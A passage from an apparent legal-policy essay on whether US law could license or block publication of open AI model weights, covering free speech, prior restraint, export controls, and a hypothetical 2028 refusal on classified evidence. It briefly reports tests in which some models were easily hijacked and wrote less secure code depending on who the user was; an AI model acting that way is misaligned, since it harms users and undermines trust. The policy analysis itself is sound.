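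Weights are harder to fit into this reasoning than source code. They resemble object code in that nobody writes them line by line, nobody can read them, and most people download them to run them. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. A court could accept either argument. The training code and the paper describing a model have a much stronger claim to protection than the weights.

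If weights are speech, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger*, to a rule aimed at hacking ability, while a rule aimed at a model's political answers would face a much stricter test. Evidence of danger would then matter a great deal. The government could cite CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 on hacking, but its evidence on biology would be weaker.

### Permission before publication

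American courts are far more suspicious of laws that forbid speech in advance, called prior restraints, than of laws that punish it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint.

In the case most like a dangerous open release, however, a court blocked publication. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, partly because wrongly allowing publication might do irreversible harm. Some of the evidence was secret. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information. Supporters of licensing can cite the judge's reasoning, and opponents can cite how little the order achieved.

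When the government does require permission for speech, the leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned film censorship. It set three conditions:

1. The official may hold up publication only for a short, fixed period.
2. A court must be able to rule quickly.
3. The official has to go to court to keep the ban in place, and has to prove that it is justified.

The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. Applicants had no right to go to court, and officials could refuse a licence on grounds as broad as national security.

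A licensing law like the MONITOR Act would need such protections if weights are speech. The court order in Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* model because officials would have to persuade a judge. However, the Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that a permit system that ignores the content of speech does not need all three conditions if it has adequate standards and allows court review. The government would argue that a test of hacking ability ignores content in this way.

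### Vague and arbitrary rules

Even if weights are not speech, the constitutional guarantee of due process requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid and for officials to apply them consistently. Courts demand less precision from business regulation than from laws that restrict speech, partly because a company can often ask the regulator what a rule means.

A company could make a strong vagueness argument if the government fined it for publishing a model that crossed a secret threshold. The argument is weaker if officials first send an order naming the model and punish only disobedience, because the company then knows what it must not do. But such an order would not show that officials treat similar models alike. A phrase like "unacceptably dangerous" would leave them a lot of discretion unless published standards defined it.

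The legal test for "arbitrary and capricious" decisions comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant evidence and explain how it led to the decision. An agency can lose if it ignores an important part of the problem. For example, a court could send a decision back if the Commerce Department refused a release because the model had used too much compute, but never considered that people could already download a more dangerous one. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical predictions, though, and even more on national security.

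This test applies only to agencies. Congress could write a threshold of 10^26 FLOP into a law without giving any reasons, and a court would normally ask only whether some rational purpose might support it. Critics could therefore lose in court even if they are right that the threshold is arbitrary as policy.

### How export law escapes review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. The Commerce Department can therefore change its export rules without inviting public comment, and companies cannot challenge its decisions as arbitrary and capricious. The exemption covers the kind of power the department used against Anthropic's models in June.

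A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, though the second argument rarely succeeds. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, made that argument, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend its listing.

Open-weight developers are separately protected because the export regulations do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is "published", meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting a file on an open website is enough, so an American developer can put weights online without an export licence. However, a licence agreement that stopped users from sharing the file might take the model outside the exclusion.

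The department can narrow this protection because the exclusion is in its own regulations. It did so in 2020, so that controls could apply to files posted online for making certain gun parts on 3D printers and similar machines. It could try to do the same for the weights of some AI models, again without public comment or the usual review. The developers' best defence would then be the First Amendment, so the unsettled question of whether it protects weights matters in practice.

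### Two proposals for a better bargain

Vagle would build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide whether weights are speech. This is sensible because if Congress left the protections out and a court later ruled that weights were speech, the whole system could collapse, perhaps just as a dangerous model was about to appear. Most of the protections would be good policy even if weights were not speech, because they address the complaints about missing standards and reasons.

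A law on the *Freedman* model might give officials 30 days to approve a release or go to court, and give the judge another 30 days to rule. If officials missed their deadline, the developer could publish. But the best tests can take longer than 30 days. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks. Officials would have to rely on quicker tests or start testing before the model was finished. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators could start early, though few small developers would want government staff on site.

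Deciding who should bear the burden of proof is harder. If officials have to prove danger, some dangerous models will be released because the evidence is incomplete, and nobody will be able to recall them. If developers have to prove safety, officials can block almost any model by asking for another test. The law could require officials to present evidence of serious danger without requiring them to prove it with certainty.

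Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a trade instead of a licensing requirement. The leading AI companies want an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from penalties when they cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions passed independent risk evaluations.

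The institute argues that many developers choose Chinese models because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. It also cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to hijack than American ones, and in which several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. If American weights were released regularly, any cloud company could host them, and competition would push prices towards the cost of computing. That would reduce dependence on China without banning anything. It would also avoid most of the prior-restraint problem, because a company that did not want the safe harbour could still choose whether to publish its models.

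The proposal's weakness is that the companies control much of what the public would get. "Capable" could come to mean a model that nobody wants any more, particularly since the companies fear that rivals will distil whatever they publish. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators to finish on time. If most strong models failed the evaluation, the companies might keep their antitrust protection and publish little in return. Antitrust law exists partly to stop dominant firms from coordinating, and an agreement on security could spread to prices or release dates. The proposal also wouldn't stop a developer outside the scheme from publishing a dangerous model.

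### A refusal based on classified evidence

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a small American company wants to publish a model's weights. In a classified test, the model took over a simulated water utility in six of ten attempts. Officials also have secret intelligence that a criminal group is waiting for a model like this. They refuse permission and tell the company only that the release would endanger national security.

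The company would want to know which ability caused the refusal, since it might be able to weaken that ability. It would also want to check the test for mistakes and ask whether existing open models do just as well on it. The table shows how much of this the company could probably do under each design. The entries for the bills assume that courts can review decisions in the ordinary way unless Congress rules out review.

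| Design | What the company could learn | What it could contest | Where it could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 White House review, if officials ended the exemption for open models | Whether the model was covered, but not the threshold | Very little formally, though it could decline to take part | Nowhere under the order itself |
| Export controls, if officials narrowed the "published" exclusion | Reasons, as far as security allowed | A proposed refusal, within 20 days | A senior Commerce official; a court only on narrow grounds |
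| SAFE AI Act or MONITOR Act | Which standard the model failed | The test result and the reasoning | A federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | The government's case to the judge, apart from secret parts | Whether the harm was imminent and large enough | A higher court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Which listed trait the model had | Whether it really had the trait | A federal court |
| Licence with *Freedman* protections | Reasons within a fixed time | The evidence, with the burden on officials | A court that had to rule quickly |
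| Antitrust safe harbour | The evaluator's findings | The evaluation | It could leave the scheme and publish |

The company would have some minimum rights even under a secretive system. In 2012 Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon after a national-security review. Two years later a federal appeals court held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, although the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision. That right would not help the company much here, because the test and the intelligence are both classified. In another case, about a charity's frozen assets, an appeals court ruled in 2012 that the Treasury should have considered an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the secret material.

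A cleared expert could be especially useful to the AI company. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so the expert could ask for more runs. The expert could also ask officials to run the same test on the best open model already available. If that model succeeded as often, the refusal would not protect anyone from the ability the test measured. Officials could share both results without revealing how the test worked or where the intelligence came from.

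The company would still have to keep the weights private during the appeal. If a court allowed publication at once and a higher court later disagreed, the weights would already be public. But the model could lose most of its value during a year's delay, because rivals abroad would keep publishing. A fast appeal would therefore help an open-weight developer more than a generous one.
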